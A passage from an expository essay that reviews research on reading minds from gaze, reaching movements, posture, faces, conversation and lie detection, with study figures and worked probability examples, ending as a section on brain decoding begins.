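People can sometimes recognise these tasks as well. Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, showed students four seconds of someone else's eye movements and asked whether that person had been searching, memorising or rating. Chance was again 33%. The students recognised searching best when they saw the fixations as circles on a black background, with larger circles for longer pauses. They then identified it 62% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second. The first figure is less reliable because all the searching came from one person, compared with four in the second experiment. At best, the students recognised memorising about 40% of the time, and they did not reliably recognise rating in either experiment.

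Showing the judges the original scene made them worse at recognising searching from the circles. They were right 45% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. The letter could have been anywhere, so the objects in the scene were irrelevant and may have distracted them. This could partly explain why Greene and colleagues' judges failed.

People who are searching make more and shorter fixations. In the second experiment, 21 of the 47 judges who saw circles on black recognised searching more often than chance, and they tended to be right when the fixations were short. The other 26 tended to be right when the fixations were long, which suggests that they noticed fixation length but interpreted it backwards.

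### Recent attempts to read questions from gaze

*Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) repeated Yarbus's experiment with 144 people, the original painting and seven tasks. The researchers divided the painting into seven areas and compared the proportion of time each person spent on each, which separates what people look at from how long they take. One viewer spent about 18 seconds on the painting and another under five, but both spent a little under half of that time on the visitor. The researchers could identify the task more often than chance, but only for a painting whose important areas they had marked out in advance.

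People doing different tasks can move their eyes in similar ways. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, found that people viewing a scene freely moved their eyes much as people describing it did, but differently from people counting or searching for objects. Someone who shows this pattern may be preparing a description, or may have no instructions and just be trying to understand the scene.

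Reading allows a finer test, because a reader can have any number of questions in mind. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) used eye recordings of 180 people reading paragraphs of news articles, each to answer a question seen beforehand. There were 486 questions, three for each paragraph. The best program identified which of the three the reader had been given 49.3% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

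The program succeeded mostly by identifying where in the paragraph the answer was. When it had to distinguish questions with answers in different parts of the text, it was right 70.9% of the time, against a chance level of 55.3%. (Chance is above 50% because two of the three questions shared a location.) When the answers were in the same part, it was right 57.3% of the time, against a chance level of 49.9%. It was most accurate for readers who spent more time on the relevant words and less on the rest.

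Mondal, Samaras and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-to-text Generation*, trained a language model to describe what a viewer was trying to do from their gaze. When people searched photographs for one of 18 kinds of object, the model named the object correctly 77.3% of the time if it was there. Part of that accuracy is due to searchers usually finishing by looking at what they have found. A simpler model that described only the last thing they looked at was right 61.8% of the time. When the object was missing, so that viewers could not have looked at it, the full model's accuracy fell to 44.3%, still far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing.

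The model did much worse when it had to write out the question a person was trying to answer by looking at a picture. GPT-4 rated how well the model's attempts matched the real questions, giving them an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone looking at a red car may be asking whether it is parked, who owns it or whether there are any other cars, and her eyes may go to much the same places in each case. The model could easily tell whether someone was searching or answering a question, but Mondal and colleagues suspect that it was recognising differences between the recording set-ups.

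### When the target knows that someone is watching

Because other people can see where a person looks, the person can use their eyes to send a message as well as to take in information. In the sandwich study, some customers looked at an ingredient, then at the worker, then back at the ingredient, as if to say "that one". Others looked at the worker, then at an ingredient, then at the worker again, apparently to check that he had understood. Huang and colleagues suggest that their program, which did not use the order of these glances, might improve if it did. But one customer made the second pattern very clearly and then asked for something else.

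A signal of this kind makes mindreading easier because the target is helping, so the 76% accuracy may partly reflect customers who wanted the worker to understand them. The observer still has to notice the signal and recognise who it is for. Someone who mistakes a glance past his ear for direct gaze may think a stranger is trying to get his attention.

A target who wants to mislead can exploit the same habits. Suppose a basketball player has two open teammates and passes equally often to each. When he isn't trying to deceive anyone, he looks at the receiver on 80% of his passes. If he deliberately looks at the wrong teammate on a quarter of all his passes, a defender who follows his eyes will be right only 60% of the time. If he does it on three passes out of eight, the figure falls to 50%, and the defender learns nothing from his gaze. He has to mix honest looks with false ones to hide his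 intention, because if he always looked at the wrong teammate, the defender could go the other way.

The defender therefore has to consider both where the player is looking and what he expects her to conclude from it. She can't predict how well she will do from accuracies measured on people with no reason to hide anything. The player can mislead her because covert attention lets him watch a teammate from the corner of his eye. This would be harder for a customer who doesn't yet know what is on the table, because she has to look for the ham before she can ask for it, though she could also look at the turkey for a while to mislead an observer.

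## How much movement, posture and facial expression reveal

A woman who looks at a bottle will often reach for it next. As she reaches, a man across the table may want to know whether she will drink from it or pass it to him. Defenders of direct perception think he can sometimes see her intention in the reach itself. Psychologists have tested this idea by comparing how much information about intention a movement carries (encoding) with how much of that information observers use (readout).

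### Measuring encoding and readout

*Kinematic coding* (Becchio, Pullar and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with the example of people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pass it to someone. Kinematics describes movement by positions, speeds and angles. Researchers record many reaches with each intention, ending each recording when the hand arrives at the bottle, before the drink or the pass. Nobody reaches exactly the same way twice, and the two sets of reaches overlap, as eye movements do for different tasks.

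The researchers then fit a model that estimates the intention behind each reach. Its inputs, K₁ to Kₙ, are features such as the height of the wrist halfway through the movement. A common choice is logistic regression:

P(drink) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁K₁ + … + wₙKₙ)))

Fitting the model means finding the weights, w, that best predict the true intentions. The constant b allows for one intention being more likely from the start. The share of reaches the model classifies correctly is the measure of encoding.

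Next, observers watch videos of the same reaches and guess the intentions. The researchers fit the formula again, this time to predict an observer's guesses, including the wrong ones. The new weights measure her readout, showing which features she uses and what she takes them to mean.

Here is an invented example. A woman reaches for a bottle to drink from it. Compared with the average reach, her wrist is 0.5 units higher, her hand is tilted 1.5 units further, and her thumb is 1 unit lower. The wrist and the tilt carry information about her intention, but the thumb doesn't. With b at zero, the formula gives these results:

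| Who judges the reach | Weight on wrist | Weight on tilt | Weight on thumb | Probability of "drink" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Good observer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Observer who notices no differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Observer who watches the thumb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Observer who misreads the tilt | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.38 |

Over many reaches, the observer who notices nothing and the one who watches the thumb would both be right about half the time. Researchers can tell them apart with the readout model, which can predict only the thumb-watcher's guesses. Someone who misreads an informative feature can do worse than chance, and would improve by learning to interpret it the other way round.

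### To drink or to pour

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. They used markers on the hand to calculate 16 features at ten points during each reach. A statistical model correctly identified the intention behind 92.3% of movements that were not used to fit it.

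People did much worse. The researchers showed 18 viewers the 100 most typical reaches from half of the recordings. The viewers scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the probability that a viewer leans more towards "drink" for a randomly chosen drinking reach than for a randomly chosen pouring reach. Another 17 people saw all 256 reaches from that half. They scored 0.53 overall, statistically no better than chance, and 51.9% of their answers were correct.

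Viewers tended to answer "drink" when the wrist was more than about 14 cm above the table late in the reach. Cavallo and colleagues then used their model of viewers' guesses to pick the 100 reaches from the other half of the recordings that should be easiest to read. A new group got 67.7% of these right, close to the predicted 69.7%, so the researchers had evidently worked out what viewers were looking at. But they had selected these reaches for being readable, so the result doesn't show how readable reaches usually are.

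Viewers may fail to recognize an intention from a movement because they can't see the relevant differences or because they don't know what the differences mean. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020) tested these explanations separately in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute Intention to Action*. They showed 16 people pairs of reaches, one for drinking and one for pouring, and asked which was which. About 57% of the answers were right. Another 19 people judged which reach raised the wrist higher, and they were right about 82% of the time. Wrist height was one of the most informative features, so people were much better at seeing a useful cue than at using it.

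The researchers also used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the left inferior parietal lobule, a brain region that is active when people watch others act. Afterwards, the participants could no longer tell the intentions apart better than chance, but they were no less confident. They still relied on informative features but more often took them as signs of the wrong intention. The people judging wrist height did about as well as before.

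Patri and colleagues and Scaliti and colleagues both report that movement encoded intention perfectly, but each team described just 60 reaches with 64 features. With that many features, a flat boundary can almost always separate 60 reaches into two groups, even if the groups are random. The fitting method favoured using few features, which reduces the problem, but Scaliti and colleagues got their perfect score on the same reaches they had used to fit the model. Their results remained highly significant when they tested the model on reaches it hadn't seen, so the movements did contain information about intention, though the perfect score exaggerates how much. The 60 reaches came from at most 17 people, so even in that test the model had probably learned from other reaches by the same person, an advantage that someone watching a stranger doesn't have.

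### Using a cue without being asked

People in ordinary life aren't told to choose between "drink" and "pour", so Scaliti and colleagues tested whether 20 viewers would use information from a reaching movement when the task didn't require it. Each trial showed a reach and then a photograph of a man drinking or pouring, and the viewers only had to say what the photograph showed. When the reach matched the photograph, they answered faster and were more likely to look first at the relevant part of the photograph (the mouth for drinking, the glass for pouring).

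An hour later, the same people judged the intentions behind the reaches. The earlier effect was stronger for reaches that each viewer could read, but it didn't depend on how much information the reach encoded. Information that viewers failed to read didn't affect what they did next.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose reaches that people could be expected to judge correctly about 75% of the time, well above the rate for a natural mixture. The reach also matched the photograph in 75% of trials, so viewers may have learned during the experiment that a high wrist usually came before a picture of drinking. Learning this would not show that they had thought about anyone's intention.

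### Autistic and non-autistic children

Autistic people often find it hard to infer intentions from movement. They may read movement less well in general, or they may be less familiar with the way non-autistic people move. Cook, Blakemore and Press (2013), in *Atypical basic movement kinematics in autism spectrum conditions*, found that autistic adults moved their arms less smoothly than other adults. If unfamiliarity is the problem, non-autistic people should also find autistic people's movements harder to read.

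In *Intersecting kinematic encoding and readout of intention in autism* (2022), Montobbio, Cavallo and colleagues tested both explanations with 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic children aged 8 to 13. The children watched 100 reaches for a bottle, half by autistic children and half by non-autistic children, and judged whether the child reaching was going to pour from the bottle or put it somewhere. Models tested on reaches not used to train them correctly identified more than 95% of the non-autistic children's intentions and more than 90% of the autistic children's.

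As a group, the non-autistic observers did better than chance and the autistic observers did not. But many children in both groups gave answers that didn't measurably depend on the movement at all. The table counts those whose answers did, out of 35 in each row:

| Observers | Children they watched | Used the movement | Used it and beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | Non-autistic | 14 | 10 |
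| Non-autistic | Autistic | 17 | 4 |
| Autistic | Non-autistic | 5 | 1 |
| Autistic | Autistic | 9 | 2 |

Three of the non-autistic children who watched reaches by non-autistic people used the movement but did worse than chance, so they probably noticed useful features and misread them.

The results partly support both explanations. Among the children who used the movement, each group picked out informative features better when watching its own group. But the autistic children tended to misinterpret those features whoever they were watching, while the non-autistic children usually interpreted them correctly. Some of these groups are very small, and average accuracy did not differ significantly with whom the children watched.

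### Cups on an everyday table

*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used a scene more like an ordinary meal. Its 64 videos show four actors from across a table, reaching for one of four cups to drink from it or move it. Each actor wore a hat that hid the eyes, so viewers couldn't use gaze to judge the intention. Viewers saw each video once, and it stopped just before the cup left the table.

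In the first experiment, 30 people had a median accuracy of 50.8%. One statistical test put the group slightly above chance, but a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for this. The researchers also measured activity in a muscle that opens the mouth, in case viewers were silently rehearsing the act of drinking, but its activity did not differ between the two kinds of reach.

In the second experiment, whose plan was published in advance, 50 people recruited online were told to watch the arm and hand. Their average accuracy was 46.9%. The results were about 25 times as likely if people can't beat chance at this task as if they can.

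An accuracy of 46.9% is also further below 50% than luck would usually produce with so many answers. Half the videos showed drinking, so someone who ignored the movements would be right about half the time, even if they preferred one answer. The viewers may have shared an idea of how people reach for a drink that was wrong for these actors. If so, the movements contained some information, but the viewers misread it. But everyone saw the same 64 videos, so a few misleading ones could have lowered the whole group's score.

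These results conflict less with Cavallo and colleagues than the title suggests. In both studies, people who saw an unselected set of reaches did no better than chance, or barely better. They succeeded when they saw reaches that researchers had picked as typical or readable or, in Patri and colleagues' experiment, when they could compare one reach with another. The tasks also differed, since tilting a bottle to pour places different demands on the hand from moving a cup.

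Nobody knows how much information the everyday reaches encoded, because Rutkowska and colleagues did not track the actors' movements. They suggest that future studies should measure both encoding and readout in natural scenes. Such a study should also test its encoding model on people whose reaches were not used to fit it, since an observer watching a stranger has not seen that person reach before.

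### When the setting has already suggested the answer

At a real table, the man can usually see more than a hand. Suppose an empty glass next to the bottle makes him 90% sure that the woman will pour, but then her reach looks more like a drinking reach. If he reads reaches correctly 57% of the time, as Patri and colleagues' participants did, he should still be 87% sure that she will pour. If he were right 92.3% of the time, like Cavallo and colleagues' model, he should be only 43% sure that she will pour, and so expect her to drink. These calculations assume that he misreads both intentions equally often. For people, then, the setting will normally matter far more than the movement.

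Expectations can also change what people think they saw. *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments in which a person said something like "I'm really hungry!" and then reached towards a doughnut or a hammer. The hand vanished partway, and viewers reported where they had last seen it. Their answers shifted towards the object that suited the stated goal, especially when the reach direction was ambiguous. The shift did not appear when the person said "I'm really not hungry!"

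Combining a prior with a blurred view of a hand is reasonable and may give a better estimate of where the hand was. But if the observer then treats the adjusted position as new evidence that the person wants the doughnut, she counts the remark about hunger twice.

### Winners' bodies and losers' faces

Posture can reveal much more than a reach does, at least about strong emotions. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell winners from losers by the body alone, but not by the face alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Body language, not facial expressions, broadcasts what's happening to us* (2012), Aviezer attributes this to positive and negative expressions becoming more alike when emotions are extremely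 intense.

The researchers also put winners' faces on losers' bodies and vice versa. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that viewers mostly judged the feeling by the body but thought they could see it in the face. Someone who is sure that a player's face shows delight may therefore be judging by his raised fists.

Other researchers have repeated parts of this work. FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and one mixed result. In the successful replication, from 2018, people again rated winners' bodies as more positive than losers' bodies. The test reported in the entry compared only bodies, so it doesn't confirm the more surprising claim about faces. The mixed result comes from five experiments in *I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026). They reproduced the original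 effect on ratings of positive and negative feeling, but only partly extended it to other tasks.

Faces can contain information about emotion that viewers fail to use. *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015) analysed the muscle movements in winners' and losers' faces and found that smiling and an open mouth were more common among winners, yet viewers gave the two sets of faces almost identical ratings. In *Perception of emotion in the facial expressions and body language of athletes*, viewers rated losing tennis players' faces as more positive than winning ones, and became more accurate when they could see the body too. Much of the inaccuracy in judging these faces therefore comes from how viewers read them.

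In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on everyday expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none, as when someone scowls because he is concentrating.

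A facial expression is limited evidence of emotion because people don't always show an emotion in the same way, and the same expression can have different causes. Suppose a man is angry in 100 moments out of 1,000 and scowls in 30 of them. In the other 900, he scowls 90 times because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes. A scowl is then three times as likely when he is angry as when he isn't, but only a quarter of his scowls mean that he is angry. Even an observer who could measure every muscle in his face would need to know what he was doing at the time to tell why he was scowling.

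### Poker players' arms

Poker players have good reason to control their faces but may pay less attention to their arms. In 2013, Michael Slepian and colleagues showed untrained viewers short clips of professionals placing bets at the World Series of Poker. Viewers who saw only the players' arms could judge how good their cards were slightly better than chance, but those who saw only the face or the whole upper body could not. Players with better cards tended to move their chips more smoothly.

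A view of a player's whole upper body includes the arms, so it must contain at least as much information about the cards as a view of the arms alone. Viewers who saw the whole upper body did worse because they made poorer use of that information. They may have spent their time looking at a face that revealed nothing about the cards, or one that the player was using to mislead them.

A poker player's cards affect his arm movements only through what he thinks of them. A beginner who wrongly believed that he had a winning hand might push his chips forward as smoothly as a player who had one. An observer could correctly infer from the movement that the beginner was confident and still be wrong about whether to fold.

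### How far ahead a movement reveals a plan

Becchio and colleagues distinguish the plans that affect a movement by how many steps ahead they extend. The shape of a hand reaching for a bottle reflects the bottle's size and shape. It can also reflect whether the person will drink from the bottle or pass it, and sometimes what someone else will do with it afterwards. In *Individual differences in reading social intentions from motor deviants*, untrained observers could tell whether a person was reaching for an object to use it herself or to make it available to a partner.

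Reaching movements also encode how confident people are in a choice, how much they value what they have chosen, and when they change their minds. *Integrative sensorimotor coding and the neurophysiology of intent* (Birmpas, O'Reilly and Delis, 2025) adds that judgements of weight are related to activity in the lifting arm and small shifts in posture.

All these mental states affect how someone needs to move or how readily she does it. A reach is much less likely to encode a state that affects neither, such as her reason for being generous. The movement probably doesn't contain that information, and practice at watching hands won't help. When people drink or pour in the laboratory, however, their movements contain far more information than observers use, so the problem is mostly that observers fail to read it. Patri and colleagues' participants could already see how high a wrist rose, so training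 might help them learn what the height means.

The gap between encoding and readout also gives people some control over what others learn from their movements. Someone demonstrating an action may exaggerate it, though Becchio and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether exaggeration adds information to the movement or only makes existing information easier to read. A deceiver only needs to change the features that her observer uses. If the man at the table judges by the height of her wrist, she can fool him by raising it, even if a camera recording of the angle of her hand would still reveal her intention.

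## How accurately people judge each other's thoughts, feelings and lies

Researchers can check a guess about why a woman is reaching for a bottle by waiting to see whether she drinks or pours, but they can't check a guess about a silent thought this way. If a man thinks his wife was bored at dinner, nobody can say whether he was right without an independent record of how she felt. Wu, Sheppard and Mitchell, in *Interpreting signals in other people's behavior to sense things about them*, call this requirement the truth condition. Psychologists have tried to meet it by asking the person being judged what she was thinking, giving her something to think about, and recording her reaction to an event they control.

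### What counts as the right answer

Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, argue that because thoughts and feelings are subjective, the person being judged more or less has to supply the correct answer. Wu and colleagues object that we can rely on her report only if she knows what she was thinking, can put it into words and chooses to be honest. People with alexithymia, for example, find it very hard to describe their own emotions.

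Valanides, Sheppard and Mitchell (2017), in *How accurately can other people infer your thoughts*, note that targets usually report their thoughts while watching a video of themselves. They worry that a target who can't recall what she was thinking may work it out from her face and words on the screen, as the observer does. The two could then agree and both be wrong.

In some experiments, a researcher offered people a gift, and observers who saw only their reactions guessed what kind of gift it was. The researcher knows the right answer without asking anyone. But an observer who has learned which faces go with which gifts could guess correctly without considering the recipient's mind at all. A correct guess also doesn't show that the observer knows how the recipient felt, because two people may feel quite differently about the same gift.

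Giving the target a topic comes closer to testing how well people judge thoughts, though the target may not keep to it. A woman told to remember a proud moment may think of her exam results, then of the friend who failed, then of lunch, and the researcher knows for certain only what she was told to do.

### Strangers, friends and couples

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known test that relies on the observed person's own report. It measures empathic accuracy, which is how well someone infers another person's thoughts and feelings as they change from moment to moment. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again, stopping at the points her partner marked, and guesses what the partner wrote. In another version,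 people who took no part in the conversation do the guessing.

Raters then compare each guess with the report. In Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues' *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (2016), a guess earned 2 points if it had essentially the same content as the report, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. The observer's score is the percentage of available points earned. Suppose a wife reports seven thoughts, so her husband can earn 14 points. If he gets one thought right and another roughly right, he scores 3/14, or 21%. A score of 20% can therefore mean that the observer was right about one thought in five and wrong about the rest, or only roughly right about two in five and wrong about the rest.

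In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers score about 20% on average and close friends about 30%. Married couples score the same as close friends or slightly higher. People who know only the general theme of a conversation, and what people like the speakers tend to think, score about 5%, which is the closest this test has to a chance level. The highest scores seem to be around 60%.

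Friends are better than strangers at reading each other's thoughts, mostly because of what they already know. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes an experiment that found this advantage among male friends. Similar personalities and livelier conversation didn't explain the difference, and the researchers attributed it to knowledge the friends had gained from earlier meetings.

Knowing someone well doesn't always help, though. Hinnekens and colleagues had 155 couples, together for 12 years on average, discuss a real problem in their relationship for 11 minutes. The partners scored about 20% for thoughts and 21% for feelings, no better than Ickes's strangers. The comparison is rough, because the raters were different and the video stopped every 90 seconds rather than at moments the targets chose. People in a quarrel may also prefer not to know what their partner is thinking. Hodges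 and colleagues cite an experiment in which people listened to their partners discuss how attractive other people were. Those whose relationships were threatened by the discussion read their partners' thoughts less accurately.

Effort also affects accuracy. Ickes told Bye that women did better when researchers reminded them that women are supposed to be empathic, and that men caught up with women when researchers paid them for accuracy. Feedback during a session raised accuracy by about 10% on average. Observers could therefore pick up some of what they miss by trying harder, as with the hand movements that people could see but didn't know how to use.

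Hodges and Kezer (2021) report the lowest scores, in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*. They showed 326 White American students interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East, and the students averaged 9%. Students who relied on stereotypes did slightly better, though Hodges and Kezer had expected them to do worse. The stereotypes were milder than the researchers had feared, and included being hard-working and liking to eat with friends. A stereotype works as a prior, so whether it helps or hurts accuracy depends on how well it fits the person.

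These findings don't show that some people are good at reading minds in general. In another test, observers use a dial or slider to track how positive or negative a target feels from second to second. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that gave people both tests, and it found no correlation between the scores.

### Pride, excitement, shame and guilt

Valanides and colleagues tested what observers could tell from a person's face when nothing was happening to that person. They sat 28 students alone at a laptop that displayed the words "pride", "excitement", "shame" and "guilt", one at a time. For each word, the students had 30 seconds to recall a time they had felt that emotion intensely, while the laptop's camera filmed them without their knowledge. Another 32 students then watched all 112 videos without sound and guessed which word had been on the screen.

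The observers could tell positive words from negative ones better than chance, but could not reliably tell pride from excitement or shame from guilt. They also guessed negative words too often, perhaps because a person thinking quietly tends to look glum.

Identifying one of four equally common words takes two bits of information. An observer who perfectly sorted the positive words from the negative ones would gain one bit, but these observers were far from perfect. They learned nothing measurable about the other bit, and nothing at all about the events the targets were remembering, which might have been a wedding or a football match.

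Valanides and colleagues also found that observers from southern Europe did better than British ones, which they linked to growing up in more group-oriented cultures. The finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because each group had only 16 observers and the southern Europeans were all studying abroad.

### Imagining another person's view, and asking for it

People who use their own minds as a model tend to assume that others share their knowledge and tastes. An obvious remedy is to try harder to see things from the other person's perspective. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports that when 336 people were given descriptions of several mindreading tests, about two thirds predicted that taking the other person's perspective would improve accuracy.

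Across 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues tested whether people judge others more accurately when told to take the other person's perspective. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, spotting fake smiles, detecting lies and predicting a partner's preferences. The instructions produced no consistent improvement and, if anything, made people slightly less accurate. People did rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

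People's own views can sometimes help them judge someone else's. Couples tend to have similar opinions, so a husband's opinion is decent evidence of his wife's. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's views better if they had assumed they agreed about everything.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half the statements or all of them. They all then estimated how many of their predictions were exactly right.

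| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Guessing at random would get about three right. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but on average the people who had imagined their partner's day were significantly further from the true answers. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements.

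Even those who asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right. Their partners answered in ordinary speech, so the people asking still had to decide whether "I suppose so" meant a 1 or a 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Asking worked as well as it did partly because nobody had much reason to hide these opinions.

### Telling lies from truths

A liar has a reason to hide something. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) describes a typical experiment, in which students make true or false statements about their opinions or something they have seen, and other people watch the videos and judge who is lying. The researchers usually know which statements are false, which gives them an unusually good standard for measuring the viewers' accuracy.

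*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly accepted 61.34% of the true statements but recognised only 47.55% of the lies.

People called about 56% of all statements true, which raises their score for truths and lowers it for lies, so the gap between the two scores doesn't mean that they have a special talent for recognising honesty. A judge who believed everybody would get every truth right and miss every lie. When half the statements are lies, a typical judgement provides about 0.006 bits of the one bit of information needed to know whether a statement is true.

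Professional experience hardly helps people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as people without their experience, and the professionals did no better. There also doesn't seem to be a small group of gifted lie detectors. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports an analysis of individual people's accuracy in which the best scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have achieved.

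Bond and DePaulo think a double standard explains much of this. People regard their own lies as small and practical, but they imagine other liars as tormented by guilt. They look for signs of torment, which most liars don't feel, and so miss the lie. An honest person who fears she won't be believed may look tormented and be taken for a liar. In studies using silent video, viewers judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had little reason to care about being believed, and 47% when they had more. Motivation made no difference to how truthful people sounded.

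Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Better training should help if judges fail because they look for the wrong signs, which is a fault in readout, but it can't do much if the fault is in encoding, meaning that lying barely changes behaviour.

To decide between these explanations, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* compared the signs that make people seem deceptive with the signs that accompany real lies. The two overlapped a good deal. The paper concluded that people seldom rely on the wrong signs, whatever they say about eye contact, and that the main trouble is how weak the signs are. The double standard may still explain why particular honest people look guilty, but an observer who dropped it would still have mostly weak signs to rely on.

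### What an accusation is worth

In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies. Suppose instead that one statement in ten is a lie, and that judges do as well as Bond and DePaulo's did. Out of 1,000 statements, the results would be:

| | Judged a lie | Judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Truths | 348 | 552 | 900 |
| Total | 396 | 604 | 1,000 |

Of the 396 statements that the judges call lies, only 48 are lies. That is about 12%, barely more than the 10% among all the statements. The judges are right about 600 statements altogether, while someone who believed every statement would be right about 900.

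Each additional judge adds only a little evidence. An accusation multiplies the odds of a lie by about 1.23 (0.4755/0.3866). Eleven judges would all have to call someone a liar before lying became more likely than not, and that assumes their mistakes are independent. If they all watch the same nervous but honest woman, they may all make the same mistake, in which case the eleventh accusation adds almost nothing to the first.

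The calculation also assumes that judges are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo point out that people have some idea of where lies are common. A customs officer, for example, presumably expects more lies than a wedding guest does. But liars have some idea of this too, and would do better to lie where people are most trusting.

### Why people are too confident

The couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment thought they had predicted an average of 13.71 answers exactly, but they had predicted only 6.20. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. People who had asked their partners about every statement were much more accurate than the rest, but were not significantly more confident. *Through a looking glass darkly* likewise concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective way to understand someone.

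One reason is that people rarely learn whether their judgments were right. A man who wrongly thinks his wife enjoyed dinner may never hear otherwise, particularly if she is polite. Someone who believes a lie doesn't know he has missed it. If nine statements in ten are true, he can be right 90% of the time by trusting everyone, and mistakenly conclude that he is a good judge of character.

Familiarity may make this worse. After ten years together, a woman knows hundreds of things about her partner, and she can easily mistake that for knowing what he thinks about a particular matter.

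Someone can also follow changes in another person's feelings quite well and still consistently overestimate or underestimate those feelings. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, a 2026 paper about people who keep overestimating how well others understand them, distinguishes this kind of error from a failure to notice changes. Suppose a husband rates his wife's mood every evening, and his rating is always two points higher than her own. His ratings correlate perfectly with hers because he notices every rise and fall, but he always thinks she is happier than she is.

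Biased expectations can make people misjudge what someone is thinking. Ickes told Bye about a study in which married men watched a woman describe her marital problems to a therapist. Abusive husbands tended to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When the woman became upset, they reported feeling contempt for her and were much less accurate than the other men about what she was thinking. A man who expects a woman to think badly of him will interpret an ambiguous remark that way, and can then count it as more evidence that he was right.

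### The best evidence is also easy to fake

Most of the useful evidence about what someone is thinking is in what she says, though people often watch her body for clues. Hodges and Kezer describe an experiment in which observers who only heard someone inferred her thoughts about as well as observers who also saw her. Observers who saw her but couldn't make out her words on the soundtrack did worse. In another experiment, people who had only a written transcript did better than people who had only the video.

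The pattern is much the same for lies. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, people judging whether someone was lying were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both.

Words help observers judge what someone is thinking because they can specify the thought. Hodges and Kezer give the example of a woman who looks happy in a bar. She may be glad that the working day is over, or pleased that the man beside her is flirting with her. Her smile fits both explanations, but she could say in a sentence which is right.

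People don't always say what they are thinking, even when they aren't lying. One man in Hodges and Kezer's interviews said he was trying to think of a word in English, and later reported that he had been thinking about a word in English. But another was thinking about a motto he had recently come up with while he told the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself. Students who stuck close to what the men were saying guessed their thoughts more accurately, and this helped a little even when the thoughts matched the words poorly.

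Speakers can use words to specify what they think, but they can just as freely specify something false. A man can say "I was at the office until nine" just as easily if he was somewhere else. If he is equally likely to say it whether or not it's true, his wife learns nothing from it about where he was. Slight differences in how he says it won't help her much either. She would do better to find out who else was working late and ask them.

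## How finely thoughts can be read from brain activity

A man who falsely says he was at the office until nine can keep his voice steady, but he presumably remembers where he was, and something in his brain stores that memory. On the fourth view of mindreading, an observer can't read that memory only because she lacks a good enough instrument. If different thoughts always involve different brain states, then an observer who could measure brains finely enough, and who knew what the measurements meant, could tell the thoughts apart. She could also detect the pain that Putnam's super-super-Spartans hide from everyone else.

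By the data processing inequality, the brain should carry at least as much information about a person's thoughts as the face does, although a recording of the brain can lose some of that information.

### Ten bits per second

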